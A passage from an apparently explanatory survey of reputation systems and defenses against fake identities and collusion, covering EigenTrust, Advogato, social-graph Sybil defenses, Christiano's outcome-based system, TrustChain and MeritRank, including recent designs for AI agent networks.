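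Donato and colleagues proposed also running the calculation with every trust edge reversed, so that trust flows from the roots to the peers who rated them positively, then to the peers who rated those peers, and so on. Spies who vouch only for cheats then receive no trust. Spies can get around this by also praising a few honest peers, so Donato and colleagues added a "dishonesty" score for peers that give false ratings. They report fewer bad downloads with the combined methods than with EigenTrust alone, including under these subtler attacks.

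Honest suppliers may also give unreliable ratings, even when they aren't colluding. Fan and colleagues repeated the 2003 simulations but had honest suppliers sometimes give dishonest ratings, perhaps out of jealousy. When 40% of these suppliers' ratings were dishonest and cheats made up 10% to 30% of the network, EigenTrust produced more bad downloads than choosing suppliers at random. Their replacement, EigenTrust++, scores a peer's ratings separately from its service and passes trust mainly between peers whose behaviour and ratings are similar.

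### EigenTrust on real logs

The best test of EigenTrust on real behaviour used Maze, a file-sharing network run by Peking University. *An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2007) draws on about a month of complete logs from 2005, covering 161,000 users and 32 million transfers. Maze gave users points for uploading. Some people collected points by sending the same files back and forth, or by uploading to throwaway accounts of their own. One user uploaded the same three-gigabyte DVD image 29 times.

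The researchers identified 14 likely colluders from their traffic, then ran EigenTrust on the logs to see if it would give them low scores. They chose ten well-known users as trust roots and set a to 0.1. Some colluders scored low, but many scored as high as ordinary users who uploaded similar amounts.

One colluder, called Larry, had uploaded 29.7 gigabytes, nearly all of it to his partners. But a trust root, Ted, had once downloaded 734 kilobytes from him, which raised Larry's score roughly eightfold. Without that download, Larry would have ranked 1,905th instead of 334th. It had such a large effect because Ted downloaded little overall, so even 734 kilobytes earned Larry 0.59% of Ted's trust. As one of ten roots, Ted held at least 1% of all the trust in the network and passed on 90% of it. Larry's share was about 0.00005 of the network's total trust, which accounts for most of the rise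 in his score.

A second drawback of a large *a* is that it makes an attack edge from a root more valuable, even though it limits what a closed group can do with the trust it receives. Lian and colleagues found that placing less trust in the roots weakened Larry's boost.

EigenTrust also gave some honest users low scores. Wayne, a university student, had served 722 other users and showed no sign of collusion. But most of those users were at his university, which had downloaded 5.6 terabytes from the rest of the network and uploaded only 172 gigabytes to it. Little trust flowed in from outside, so EigenTrust scored the campus much like a large colluding group. Wayne's fellow students had good reason to trust him, but a global score couldn't reflect that.

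Maze was an imperfect test. Lian and colleagues used the amount downloaded instead of ratings, so a user who sent a bad file still gained trust from it. The colluders were trying to earn points rather than spread decoys, and the researchers couldn't be certain of anyone's intentions. Even so, the logs show how easily someone can get an attack edge from a trusted user who is only looking for a file.

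### Objections to the trust roots

Kamvar and colleagues called the roots essential and said that they must not include any member of a malicious collective. They suggested having very few and noted that the roots could remain anonymous, but left others to work out how to choose them. Critics have mostly attacked this part of the design. *Trust beyond reputation* (2011) objects that the roots become targets and that nothing guarantees they will stay trustworthy. Cotronei, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024) object that the method raises the roots' reputation and lowers everyone else's. Chiluka, Andrade and colleagues, in *Personalizing EigenTrust in the Face of Communities and Centrality Attack* (2012), found that even with its roots in place, EigenTrust was vulnerable to a targeted attack and to the way networks divide into communities.

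Traupman found that Sybil identities created by a corrupt root had, on average, nine times the reputation of those created by anyone else, and that the root lost only about 5% of its own score by creating them. Traupman called the roots' power "an invitation for corruption" and cited a theorem that complete protection against Sybil identities is impossible when everyone sees the same scores.

EigenTrust also has a more practical problem in markets. Simone, Škorić and Zannone (2012) note in *Flow-based reputation* that most systems of this type rank participants without giving absolute values. EigenTrust scores add up to 1, so the average in a network of 1,000 peers is 0.001, and a rule such as "pay anyone above 0.7" makes no sense. Traupman found that scores grew roughly in line with the number of transactions, so they favoured experienced sellers over trustworthy ones.

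Traupman's remedy, Relative Rank, compares a participant's score with the best scores among others who have received about as many ratings. Bad ratings now hurt a participant's rank, because they add to the number of ratings without adding to the score. In Traupman's analysis, fakes don't raise the Relative Rank of an attacker who isn't a root. Traupman proposed a personalised version for stronger protection, which doesn't require participants to agree on a common set of roots.

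### Versions for AI agents

Designers of agent networks have returned to these methods in the past two years. *The Trust Fabric* (2025) proposes a PageRank-style score for AI agents and attributes its resistance to Sybil attacks to the shape of the trust graph. That resistance also depends on how starting trust is distributed, and the proposal allows a uniform distribution, which gives a fake identity as much starting trust as an honest one. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base, allows trust to start from agents endorsed by an administrator. It combines EigenTrust with each agent's own record. An idle agent keeps its average rating, but the evidence behind the rating counts for less over time.

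Two other designs have been tested against simulated attacks. *TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) replaces the single score with a list of numbers that represents what an agent is good at. It infers the topic of each interaction from the text, and an agent passes on trust only to the extent that the topic matches its own reputation. An agent known for medicine can therefore do little for another agent's standing in finance. Interactions backed by a payment get three times the normal weight, and those with unreadable content get less than a third of it.

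Seliuchenko tested this on 50 simulated agents in eight fields, measuring what share of the top five results for a query came from the right field, averaged over ten queries. The average was 78% before any attack. Two finance agents that praised each other and spammed popular agents didn't change it. Two medical agents that praised each other and spammed others in their own field lowered it to 74%, and a ring of five finance agents raised it to 80%.

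These results are weak evidence of security. Ten queries with five results each make 50 places, so a fall of four points means two places changed. No attack involved more than five agents. The measure also shows whether an agent works in the right field, not whether it is honest, although Seliuchenko reports that the malicious agents stayed in the bottom 30% of the ranking. In the test of reputation laundering, a malicious agent sent trust to a clean one, which passed it on to a popular one. A spy would send trust the other way, from a respected agent to a cheat in the same field, and matching topics would not stop that.

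In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 agents working on five kinds of task. Ordinary EigenTrust still worked against a collective that cheated at one kind of task. The attack succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 14% when agents chose partners at random. In a second attack, the collective did good work in code generation, praised one another, and then moved to security reviews, where they did bad work. This attack succeeded 22% of the time under random choice and 38% under EigenTrust's global score. Separate scores for each kind of task brought the rate back to 22%.

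Zhang and colleagues' own version, MG-EigenTrust, cut the attack's success rate to 3%. It has no fixed roots, agents put down a deposit, and their reputation in one kind of task carries over only partly to others. Most of the improvement came from confiscating or freezing deposits when there was proof of fraud. Without those penalties, the attack succeeded 33% of the time. The simulation supplied the proof, but proof of something like a poor security review could be hard to get. The system also had a false-positive rate of 55%, which would normally mean that it flagged more than half of honest agents as attackers. Zhang and colleagues say it isn't ready for deployment and would need better thresholds, appeals and human oversight.

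*Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (2026) proposes a more direct defense against the spies. When an agent gets a bad rating, the agents that endorsed it lose reputation too, and so do the agents that endorsed them. Endorsers of agents that consistently do well are rewarded. A spy could then no longer vouch for one cheat after another without losing reputation. But an honest agent would also lose reputation when someone it had recommended in good faith turned bad, which might make it reluctant to recommend newcomers at all.

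## Advogato, social graphs and the limits on resisting fake identities

Endorsers have a reason to be careful if they lose reputation when an endorsement goes wrong. Advogato, a website for free-software developers that Raph Levien launched in November 1999, instead limited in advance how many fake accounts one careless endorsement could let in.

Members of Advogato certified one another as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master, and the site used the certificates to decide who could post articles on its front page. As Levien explained to Salon (2000), with each certificate, one person vouched that another belonged to the group. The software then used all the certificates to work out who really belonged.

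### Rationing trust

The calculation started from four trust roots written into the software, which C2 Wiki's *Advogato Trust Metric* lists as raph, miguel, federico and alan. Every account had a capacity, the most trust it could receive, which shrank with distance from the roots. Ruderman's *A comparison of two trust metrics* (2004) gives the capacities as 800 for a root, 200 for accounts one or two certificates away, 50 for those three away, and less for those farther away.

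An accepted account used up one unit of trust and could pass the rest to the accounts it certified. The software routed trust so that as many accounts as possible received a unit, which is a maximum-flow problem, and accepted those accounts. It did this once for each level, ignoring Apprentice certificates when it calculated the Journeyer level, for example. Each member received the highest level at which the software accepted them.

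Suppose Nina, who is three certificates from a root, certifies an attacker's account. Her capacity is 50 and she uses one unit herself, so at most 49 units can reach the attacker. At most 49 fakes can therefore become members, however many the attacker creates. The limit applies to Nina's account and not to each certificate, so it is still 49 if she certifies ten of the fakes, or if the attacker steals her password and issues certificates in her name. A member next to a root would let in up to 199.

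The number of accepted fakes is at most the sum of (c − 1) over all honest members who have certified an attacker's account, where c is a member's capacity.

All trust starts with the honest members and can reach the fakes only through attack edges. The honest member at the near end of each edge has at most c − 1 units to send, and each accepted fake uses up one of those units. Certificates that the fakes give one another only move trust among the fakes, so they can't bring in any more.

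### Twenty fakes again

In the earlier example, B used twenty fakes to get T full trust from A. Under maximum flow, any trust that the fakes pass to T must first travel along the edge from A to B, which has a capacity of 0.2. T therefore scores 0.2, however many fakes B creates.

A cut is a set of edges whose removal leaves no route from A to T, and the maximum flow equals the total capacity of the smallest cut. The attack edges form a cut between the honest participants and all of the attacker's identities. To raise T's score above the total capacity of these edges, the attacker has to win more attack edges or ones with larger capacity.

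B can still vouch for a hundred targets and get each of them a score of 0.2, because A calculates each score separately. In *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, Levien and Aiken (1998) proposed a flow method for checking keys and showed that it resisted attacks as well as theory allowed. But in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*, Levien (2004) concluded that this theoretical limit was very low for any method that judges each key separately. If some accepted key has only three certifiers, an attacker who takes over those three accounts can issue the same three certificates to any number of fakes, and the method has to accept them all.

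Advogato calculated trust for all accounts at once, so an attacker's accounts competed with one another for the same trust. But a new certificate could cause another member to lose their place, although it never reduced the total number of members. The calculation also needed the whole graph of certificates, whereas GnuPG can validate a key from a handful of signatures.

### A gap in the proof

Ruderman found that an attacker could raise the capacities of the members it had fooled. A member's capacity depended only on their distance from the roots, so a certificate from an account near the roots brought its recipient closer and let them pass on more trust.

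In Ruderman's example, an attacker fools one member with a capacity of 400 and 400 fringe members with a capacity of 1 each. If the effort to fool a member is proportional to their capacity, the attack takes 800 units of effort. At these capacities, the fringe members have nothing to pass on, so the attacker could get at most 399 fakes accepted. But the attacker can use an account certified by the first member to certify all 400 fringe members. This raises each fringe member's capacity to 25, and the limit on fakes to 400 × 24 + 399 = 9,999.

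The attacker wouldn't necessarily get that many. Only 399 units can reach the fringe through the well-placed member, so the rest would have to come from other honest members with trust to spare. But the proof no longer rules out that number. Ruderman estimated in a blog post, *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, that an attacker could gain trust in proportion to the square of the resources spent on the attack.

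PageRank doesn't have this weakness if its random walks start only from trusted pages. When a walk has a 15% chance of stopping at each page, the attacker's pages can hold at most about 5.7 times the rank that the fooled pages held before the attack. Ruderman thought it ironic that PageRank resisted attack better than a method designed to do so.

### How the site fared

About 18 months after the launch, Levien reported more than 1,000 active accounts and an "extremely low level of trolls, spam, and other forms of abuse". He called this strong anecdotal evidence that the method worked. It is hard to tell how much the method contributed, since a small site for programmers may not have attracted many determined attackers.

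Members were often careless about whom they certified. Someone had registered the name "rms", the usual handle of Richard Stallman, the leader of the free-software movement. By December 2004, 288 members had certified this fake account as a Master, the fourth-highest number on the site, and the software accepted it as a Master. One member was fairly sure that the account wasn't Stallman's but certified it anyway, reasoning that Stallman deserved the recognition. Ruderman noted that whoever owned the account could have certified accounts that misbehaved.

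The site's use of certificates also encouraged inaccurate ones. It displayed them publicly, so members could feel pressure to rate a friend as a Master. GnuPG avoids this pressure by keeping owner trust private. The site also used certificates to filter members' diaries, with each reader as their own trust root. That gave people a reason to certify anyone who wrote an interesting diary, regardless of their competence as a developer.

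Some members complained that people they considered cranks could still post on the front page. But the method was designed to limit how many accounts an attacker could get accepted, and a crank with a few honest supporters counted as a legitimate member. In October 2006, Advogato switched to a version of its software, *mod_virgule*, maintained by Steve Rainwater. The site shut down in 2016.

### Copying the whole network

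Levien worried a little about fixing roots in the software, but something like them is unavoidable. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function is proof against Sybil identities. A function is symmetric if it scores participants only by their position in the graph of trust edges, so swapping two participants' names only swaps their scores. PageRank is symmetric if it gives everyone the same starting trust.

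The proof works by copying the network. Suppose there are 1,000 participants, Olga has the top score, and Mallory wants to match her. Mallory creates 1,000 Sybil identities, one for each participant, and reproduces every trust edge among them. If Ben trusts Olga at 0.8, Ben's copy trusts Olga's copy at 0.8. The network now has two identical halves, so a symmetric function must give Olga and her copy the same score. Mallory now owns an identity that ties for first place, without gaining any attack edges. The only exceptions are useless functions, such as one that gives everybody the same score.

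The lecture slides *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) include a stronger version of the theorem. No symmetric function can guarantee that an attacker won't move up the ranking, even if the attacker can add only one extra identity.

The theorem doesn't apply to a personalised score, because the score starts from the asker, who has no trust edges to the copies. It also doesn't apply to a global score with fixed roots. Such scores aren't necessarily safe, though. EigenTrust has roots, and fake identities still raised an attacker's score in Traupman's simulation.

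Cheng and Friedman also gave conditions that protect the *value* of scores based on paths from the asker, meaning that none of an attacker's identities can score higher than the attacker could have scored alone. Roughly, an extra step must never make a path worth more, splitting a path among several identities must never make it count for more, and two paths can't both use the full capacity of the same edge. Maximum flow and taking only the best path both meet these conditions.

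Protecting *rank* is harder, because it means preventing an attacker from using such tricks to overtake someone who scored higher. Suppose Alice trusts Mallory at 0.5 and Olga at 0.3, and Mallory trusts Olga at 0.4. Under maximum flow, Olga scores 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 and Mallory scores 0.5. If Mallory withdraws the rating of Olga, Olga drops to 0.3 and Mallory takes first place with an unchanged score. Under the best-path rule, Mallory's rating can't lift Olga above Mallory, so Mallory can't overtake Olga by withdrawing it.

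Loiseau therefore lists maximum flow as protecting value but not rank, and the best-path rule (which the slides call PathRank) as protecting both. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) states that maximum flow also protects rank, because no fake can get a higher score than it should. This seems mistaken, since Mallory overtook Olga by lowering Olga's score.

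Stannat and colleagues rightly point out a more important limitation, which is that protecting each identity's score doesn't limit an attacker's total score across all identities. If B sets up a hundred targets with 0.2 each, none of them breaks Cheng and Friedman's conditions, yet together they have a hundred times the trust that A gave B. Stannat and colleagues therefore measure the ratio of the attacker's total score to what the attacker earned by honest work, and they show that this ratio has no limit under maximum flow.

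### Random walks among friends

From 2006, computer scientists applied similar reasoning to friendships on social networks. Their methods rest on two assumptions. First, a fake account can easily befriend other fakes but has trouble befriending real people, so there are few attack edges. Second, honest users are so well connected that a random walk from friend to friend could be almost anywhere among them after a small number of steps. This number is proportional to the logarithm of the number of users, so it stays small even in a network of millions. A short walk from an honest user therefore spreads out among honest users but rarely crosses an attack edge.

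In SybilGuard, which Haifeng Yu and colleagues introduced in 2006, the user who is checking and the suspect each send out a walk through the social graph. The checker accepts the suspect if the two walks cross. Among *n* honest users, walks of about √*n* × log *n* steps will very probably cross, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday.

Each user decides in advance where to forward a walk that arrives from a given friend. Walks that arrive along the same link therefore follow the same path from there on, so an attacker can't produce new paths by creating more identities behind one attack edge. SybilGuard accepts at most about √*n* × log *n* fakes per attack edge.

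SybilLimit, from 2008, uses many short walks instead of one long one, and compares the last link in each. This cuts the limit to about log *n* fakes per attack edge. In a network of a million users, the limit is 10 to 30, about 200 times lower than SybilGuard's.

SybilRank (2012) is closer to EigenTrust. It starts by giving trust to some accounts that the operator knows are real, and in each round every account splits its trust equally among its friends. EigenTrust continues until the scores settle, but SybilRank stops after about log *n* rounds, when trust has spread among the honest users and little has crossed to the fakes. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, so that popular users have no advantage, and ranks the accounts by the result. About log *n* fakes per attack edge can rank among the honest users.

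SybilRank's designers tested it on Tuenti, a Spanish social network. Of the 200,000 accounts it ranked most likely to be fake, about 90% were. Tuenti's existing method relied on reports from users, and about 5% of the accounts it flagged were fake. This is good evidence that many fakes in 2012 had few friends who were real users, but it doesn't show how many better-connected fakes SybilRank missed.

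### How scarce are attack edges?

All these limits are per attack edge, so they are useful only if an attacker can't get many. Boshmaf and colleagues tested this by running 102 automated accounts on Facebook for eight weeks in 2011. The accounts first sent 5,053 friend requests to users picked at random, and 19% accepted. They then sent 3,517 requests to friends of their new friends, and 59% accepted, probably because people are less suspicious of someone they share a friend with. Facebook blocked only about 20 of the accounts.

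The 102 accounts ended up with 3,055 real friends. SybilLimit's guarantee allows 10 to 30 accepted fakes per attack edge, so an attacker with that many links would be able to bring in roughly 30,000 to 90,000 fakes. The mathematics is still correct, but the limit is too high to be much help.

The assumption about honest users has problems too. *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared several of these methods and found that they all worked by detecting the community around a trusted user. If a network has clearly separated communities, an honest person in a distant one looks much like a fake. EigenTrust made this mistake with Wayne, the student whose whole university looked like a group of colluders. The paper also found that attackers in such networks could do more damage by choosing carefully whom to befriend. A link close to the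 trusted user is worth more to an attacker than one far away, and the limits per attack edge don't account well for this.

In a 2013 review of the field, Alvisi and colleagues proposed that each user build a list of accounts they could safely accept from their own part of the network, which is a more modest goal than sorting the entire network into real and fake users. This goal fits the evidence better, but it's less useful to someone who needs to judge a stranger in a distant part of the network.

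Another response is to let fake identities in but limit what they can do. Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues, in *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*, call this Sybil tolerance, as opposed to Sybil detection. Such systems treat links as credit that users draw down when they send a message or cast a vote. For example, a system can count only as many votes as can reach the vote collector through links of limited capacity. This holds an attacker to about one bogus vote per attack edge.

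AI has probably made attack edges easier to create, though there is little direct evidence of how much easier. Messina's *Digg shuts down again* quotes the closing statement of Digg, a recently relaunched site where users vote on links. AI agents and automated accounts arrived within hours of the relaunch, and Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts without getting the problem under control. This shows how easy fake identities have become to create, but Digg counted the fake accounts, not the real users who trusted them. The 2011 accounts got their results with simple scripts. An account run by a language model can hold a conversation, so it would probably do at least as well.

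Among AI agents, an attack edge may not require friendship. If a payment or a good rating counts as a trust edge, an attacker can get one by doing a small job well, much as Larry did on Maze with one small upload to a trust root.

### Learning from outcomes

The system in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) learns which users to match from how each user's dealings turn out. It doesn't use vouching, so it doesn't rely on attack edges being scarce.

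The motivating example is a community whose members can occasionally do each other favours. When Alice does Bob a favour, she loses 1 and he gains slightly more than 1 on average, though he often gains nothing. If Bob reports getting nothing, outsiders can't tell whether he was unlucky, Alice never did the favour, or he is lying. A single report is therefore almost worthless as evidence, and most pairs of members meet too rarely to learn much about each other.

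In Christiano's design, a central planner keeps a table with the probability that it will allow each pair of users to deal with each other. Every probability starts at 1. After each deal, the users report how much they gained or lost. A learning algorithm then adjusts the whole table slightly. It can "join" users who seem to do well together or "cut" links between groups that don't. If one side gains more than the other, payments or a record of debts even out the gains.

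The proof compares the honest users' results with what they would have earned had they known one another from the start and dealt only among themselves. If they were doing much worse than that, the simple adjustment of joining all the honest users and cutting them off from everyone else would help noticeably. The learning algorithm does almost as well as the best fixed adjustment of this kind, so the honest users can't stay far behind for long, and the planner doesn't need to identify them.

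For *N* users and *T* rounds, with one pair meeting in each round, Christiano proves that

honest users' total payoff ≥ payoff from dealing only with each other − O(ρ∛(NT²)).

Here ρ is the most anyone can gain or lose in one deal, and O(…) omits a constant factor. With *k* rounds per user and a fraction α of users honest, the average honest user loses at most about ρ*k*^(2/3)/α, regardless of the community's size. If *k* grows eightfold, honest users could have earned eight times as much, but the limit on their losses only quadruples, so the share they can lose halves.

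The guarantee holds however the other users behave, even if they form a coordinated majority. It therefore covers the spies that defeated EigenTrust. Spies can praise the cheats, but honest users who deal with the cheats will report losses, and the planner will learn to keep honest users away from them. The guarantee also holds for every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can use the same system. The conference version, *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016), stresses that each user needs only a constant number of interactions, however large the community.

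That constant may be large. Christiano estimated that with plausible numbers, the favour-trading example would need tens of thousands of interactions per user, though better proofs might bring this down to hundreds. Some loss is unavoidable in any system, because honest users must deal with cheats a few times to recognise them. Christiano proves that this loss is at least about ρ√*k* per dishonest user.

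The system also depends on demanding assumptions. Without a trusted central party, users need verifiable identities, a way to broadcast messages to everyone, and a shared source of randomness. Deals must happen one at a time, with everyone's report available before the next one starts. The two sides must benefit equally on average unless they can pay each other or only one side has anything at stake. A user can use the planner to decide whether to accept a proposed deal, but not to pick the best of a hundred sellers.

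The guarantee allows for malicious users, but it also depends on a group of honest users who report their results truthfully, even when understating their gains would benefit them in the short term. Christiano points out that, because of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem from economics, the full guarantee is impossible in general if everyone lies whenever it benefits them.

Fake identities remain a problem even here. The limit on losses grows with the number of dishonest users, so an attacker who creates a thousand identities can do up to a thousand times the damage. Christiano admits that the limits are "not tight enough to discourage such an attack". An attacker can also weaken the guarantee by inventing deals between fake identities, because the limit depends on the total number of deals, not just those that involve honest users.

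Christiano suggests that a newcomer could put down a deposit of at least ρ before each deal with an established user and get it back if the deal went well. An attacker would then pay for any damage, however many identities it used. Honest newcomers would need the money up front, which is a smaller version of the problem that Friedman and Resnick saw with entry fees. Someone would also have to judge whether each deal had gone well, which nobody can do in the favour example.

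## MeritRank and scores that decay

Christiano's system needs either a central planner or verified identities. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried to do without either, at first for Tribler, their own file-sharing program. Tribler's users want to avoid uploading files to free riders, who download without uploading. In 2009 a method called BarterCast used maximum flow to score users. If Ben has uploaded 20 gigabytes to Alice and Olga has uploaded 5 to Ben, Alice credits Olga with 5, however much Olga claims to have uploaded to strangers.

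According to Stannat and colleagues, who also worked at Delft, BarterCast punished free riders well but, like maximum-flow methods generally, was vulnerable to an attacker with many fake identities. A later method, NetFlow, also limited how much credit could pass through each participant. A Delft thesis by Otte found that NetFlow caps what an attacker can gain from fake identities, but Stannat and colleagues judged it ineffective at telling contributors from free riders.

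### Two signatures on every deal

All these methods need reports of who did what for whom, and peers can invent them. TrustChain, which Johan Pouwelse of Delft described in an internet draft in 2018, requires both parties to sign each report. *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (Iftode, 2026) describes the records in detail.

Suppose Alice buys a translation from Ben. Alice writes a record that describes the deal and names Ben's key. She adds a hash (a short code computed from the contents) of her previous record, then signs the result. The hashes link her records into a chain. Ben copies the description exactly into a record on his own chain, adds a pointer to Alice's record, and signs that. Each participant keeps a separate chain, so there is no shared ledger for everyone to agree on.

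The two signatures prove that both key holders accepted the same description. Ben can't rewrite the deal later, because Alice has the matching half. If he hides his latest records, other people's halves will point to positions that are missing from his chain. If he shows different chains to different people, anyone who compares them will find two signed records with the same number, which proves fraud.

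But the signatures don't prove that the work was good, that it happened at all, or that there were two parties. Mallory can hold both keys, sign both halves and produce records of a thousand flawless deals in a minute. The rule also makes complaints hard to record, because a record that calls Mallory's translation useless is complete only if Mallory signs it too.

### When fakes can earn without limit

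In 2011 Seuken and Parkes asked whether any scoring method could be safe from fakes in a network where people do work for one another. They proved that none can if it meets three conditions, all of which sound reasonable:

1. If a chain of past work connects a participant to Alice, Alice gives that participant a score above zero.
2. Participants who have never dealt with anyone don't affect other people's scores.
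3. Participants' names don't affect their scores.

In the proof, Mallory has done some work for Alice. If a stranger, Kim, works for Mallory, Alice has to give Kim a positive score. Suppose that score is high enough for Alice to do some work for Kim in return. Mallory can replace Kim with a fake identity and have it report the same work. The fake gets Kim's score by the second and third conditions, so Alice works for an identity that has done nothing.

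Stannat and colleagues objected that this attack requires Mallory to do real work for Alice first. If that work is taken into account, the attack in the proof brings only a limited return on it. Seuken and Parkes accepted the point in correspondence with them.

The impossibility holds again under the slightly stronger assumption that adding a second fake next to the first doesn't lower the first one's score. Mallory's work for Alice can then support any number of fakes, each with the full score, so the return on that work has no limit. BarterCast and NetFlow both satisfy this assumption. A chain of fakes, each vouching for the next, also gives an unlimited return if scores don't shrink along the chain.

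Stannat and colleagues also worked out conditions under which the return is always limited:

- Nobody gets a score without a chain of real work leading back to the asker.
- Fakes placed side by side behind one participant earn no more in total than a single fake would.
- The scores along an endless chain of fakes add up to a finite total.
- Someone whom Alice can reach by several paths gets no more than several people with one path each would get together.
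- A score along a path can't exceed the weakest link in it.

They guarantee only that the return is finite, so it might be a hundred times what the attacker put in. They argue that this is still useful, because an attacker who wants unlimited work has to contribute unlimited work. The second condition also hurts honest people. If Ben has ten good suppliers, they have to share what one of them would have received alone. *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (Seuken and Parkes, 2014) describes a similar trade-off, in which a system can resist the worst attacks with a weaker form of transitive trust but not with a strong one.

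### Random walks that stop early

Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) turned these conditions into a method in *MeritRank*. They conjecture that a reputation system cannot do three things at once: work without a trusted authority, cover every kind of contribution, and fully resist fake identities. Computers can check a proof that someone stored a file, for example, but no such proof exists for a helpful forum post. MeritRank therefore aims only for Sybil tolerance, which means tolerating fake identities rather than fully resisting them.

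MeritRank is a set of changes that can be made to several existing scores. The changes are easiest to understand when applied to personalised hitting time, a score from *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils* by Liu, Parkes and Seuken. The software starts many random walks at Alice that follow ratings, as in EigenTrust. A participant's score is the share of walks that reach them.

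PageRank, like EigenTrust, counts every visit, so Mallory gains from a fake that sends walks straight back. Hitting time counts a participant at most once per walk, which removes that gain. Mallory also gains little from fakes placed side by side, because a walk that leaves Mallory can go to only one of them. But Mallory can arrange the fakes in a line, so that each walk passes through all of them.

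The first of MeritRank's three decays limits what an attacker can gain from a line of fakes. The paper calls it transitivity decay, and it is a form of hop decay in which a walk stops with probability α at each step. Suppose Alice starts 1,000 walks, 100 of them reach Mallory, and Mallory has 50 fakes in a line. If walks never stopped, each fake would get 100 visits, for a total of 5,000. With α at 0.4, the first fake gets about 60 visits, the second 36 and the third 22, and even an endless line gets no more than 150 in total. In general, the fakes together get at most (1 − α)/α times the visits Mallory earned.

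Walks that stop early also miss honest people. With α at 0.4, at most 13% of Alice's walks reach a newcomer four steps away, compared with 52% at 0.15. A newcomer who has worked only for other little-known participants may get a score near zero.

The second decay penalises dependence on a single connection. Attack edges are often bridges, meaning that cutting one would separate the fakes from everyone else. For each participant, the software calculates the share of arriving walks that passed through the same intermediary. If that share reaches a threshold, the software multiplies the participant's score by 1 − β.

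If the threshold is 90% and β is 0.5, the score of Mallory's first fake falls from 60 to 30, because all 60 walks that reached it came through Mallory. The whole line of fakes now gets at most 75 visits, fewer than the 100 that Mallory earned honestly. Olga also gets 60 walks, but she keeps them all because 35 came through Ben and 25 through Carla. An honest newcomer whose only customer is Ben loses half, just like the fake. The newcomer can fix this by finding a second customer, but the fake can also escape the penalty by doing a small job for Carla that brings it just over a tenth of its walks.

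### Simulated attacks on a real forum

Nasrulin and colleagues tested MeritRank on the forum of MakerDAO, the member-governed organisation behind the cryptocurrency DAI. They collected posts, replies, likes and votes from June 2019 to May 2022 and turned them into trust edges. For instance, a like on a post counted as four units of work. The final graph had 2,057 users and 35,853 edges.

The walks started from an artificial participant linked to the ten users with the highest scores, who in effect served as trust roots. The simulated attacker was one of these ten, picked at random. After 20 weeks it began creating fake users, and it repeated the attack every week. The researchers compared the fakes' total score with the score the attacker had earned through honest work.

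Transitivity decay limited the attacker's gain under all three scores tested, though the two based on random walks did better than maximum flow. Connectivity decay, the penalty for relying on one connection, reduced the gain further. The paper reports that β = 0 removed the gain completely, but this must be a misprint, because β = 0 means no penalty. At β = 1 the gain would disappear, but so would the score of every honest participant who depended on one connection.

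The researchers also measured how much the decays changed scores on average. They preferred connectivity decay because it changed scores less than transitivity decay did. That comparison treats the scores without decay as correct, and newcomers can have large losses even when the average change across all users is small.

Nasrulin (2025), summarizing the work in *Trustworthy Foundations for Web3*, concludes that attackers benefit only in proportion to their genuine contributions. This improves on BarterCast, where the benefit had no limit. But the proportion depends on the settings, and the contributions in this work were forum posts. An attacker who can earn honest trust with one-cent jobs could afford to earn a lot of it.

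### Time decay and on-off attacks

MeritRank's third decay is by time. Each week, the software reduces every old score by a fraction γ and adds whatever the participant earned from new ratings. Nasrulin and colleagues included this decay because an attacker could otherwise create a few attack edges and benefit from them indefinitely. To their surprise, the attacker gained least with no time decay and gained more as γ rose.

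They attribute this to time decay giving new ratings more weight, while an attacker can always create new fakes. Suppose Olga has 400 points and now earns 5 a week, while Mallory's fakes start at zero and earn 20 a week. After five weeks without time decay, Olga has 425 points and the fakes have 100. If scores instead halve every week, Olga has 22 and the fakes have 39. The forum's size may have added to the effect, since even its busiest week had only 1,528 edges. A new batch of fake edges would make up a much larger share of those than of all 35,853.

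This is good evidence against using time decay to stop fakes, at least in this simple form. It doesn't test the usual reason for time decay, which is that participants change. An agent's owner might sell it or replace its model. MeritRank also has no negative ratings, so if Mallory cheats Ben, he can only stop adding to his earlier praise, which counts forever without time decay.

Suppose a market records both good and bad ratings and displays each agent's share of good ones. A rating's weight halves every 90 days, and buyers pay in advance only if the share is at least 90%. Mallory does one good job a day for two years, then starts cheating. Without time decay, Mallory can collect 81 bad ratings before the share drops below 90%. With decay, the 730 good ratings weigh about as much as 130 fresh ones, so Mallory can collect only 14.

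But old offences lose weight as well. Suppose Mallory cheats 30 buyers in one day, before any of them can post a rating, then does one good job a day until the share is back at 90%, and then cheats another 30. Switching between good and bad conduct like this is called an on-off attack. Without time decay, Mallory needs 270 good jobs to recover from each round of cheating, because it takes nine good ratings to balance one bad one. With the 90-day half-life, the number settles at about 146.

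Waiting alone leaves Mallory's share unchanged, since good and bad ratings fade at the same rate. Waiting does help if the market subtracts bad ratings from good ones, because after an idle year the 30 bad ratings count for less than two. Honest agents lose from waiting under either rule. If Olga has 100 good ratings and takes a year off, they count for about as much as six new ones. A single bad rating when she returns would lower her share to 86%, compared with 99% if ratings didn't fade.

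One remedy is to let bad ratings fade more slowly. If their half-life is 360 days and the half-life of good ratings stays at 90, Mallory must do about 583 good jobs for each round of cheating. But the weighted share of good ratings for an honest agent that fails at 5% of its jobs would then be about 83%, so buyers would have to lower their threshold, which would help Mallory. Mallory would also have more reason to drop the identity and start again, because bad ratings would last longer.

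### A TrustChain draft for AI agents

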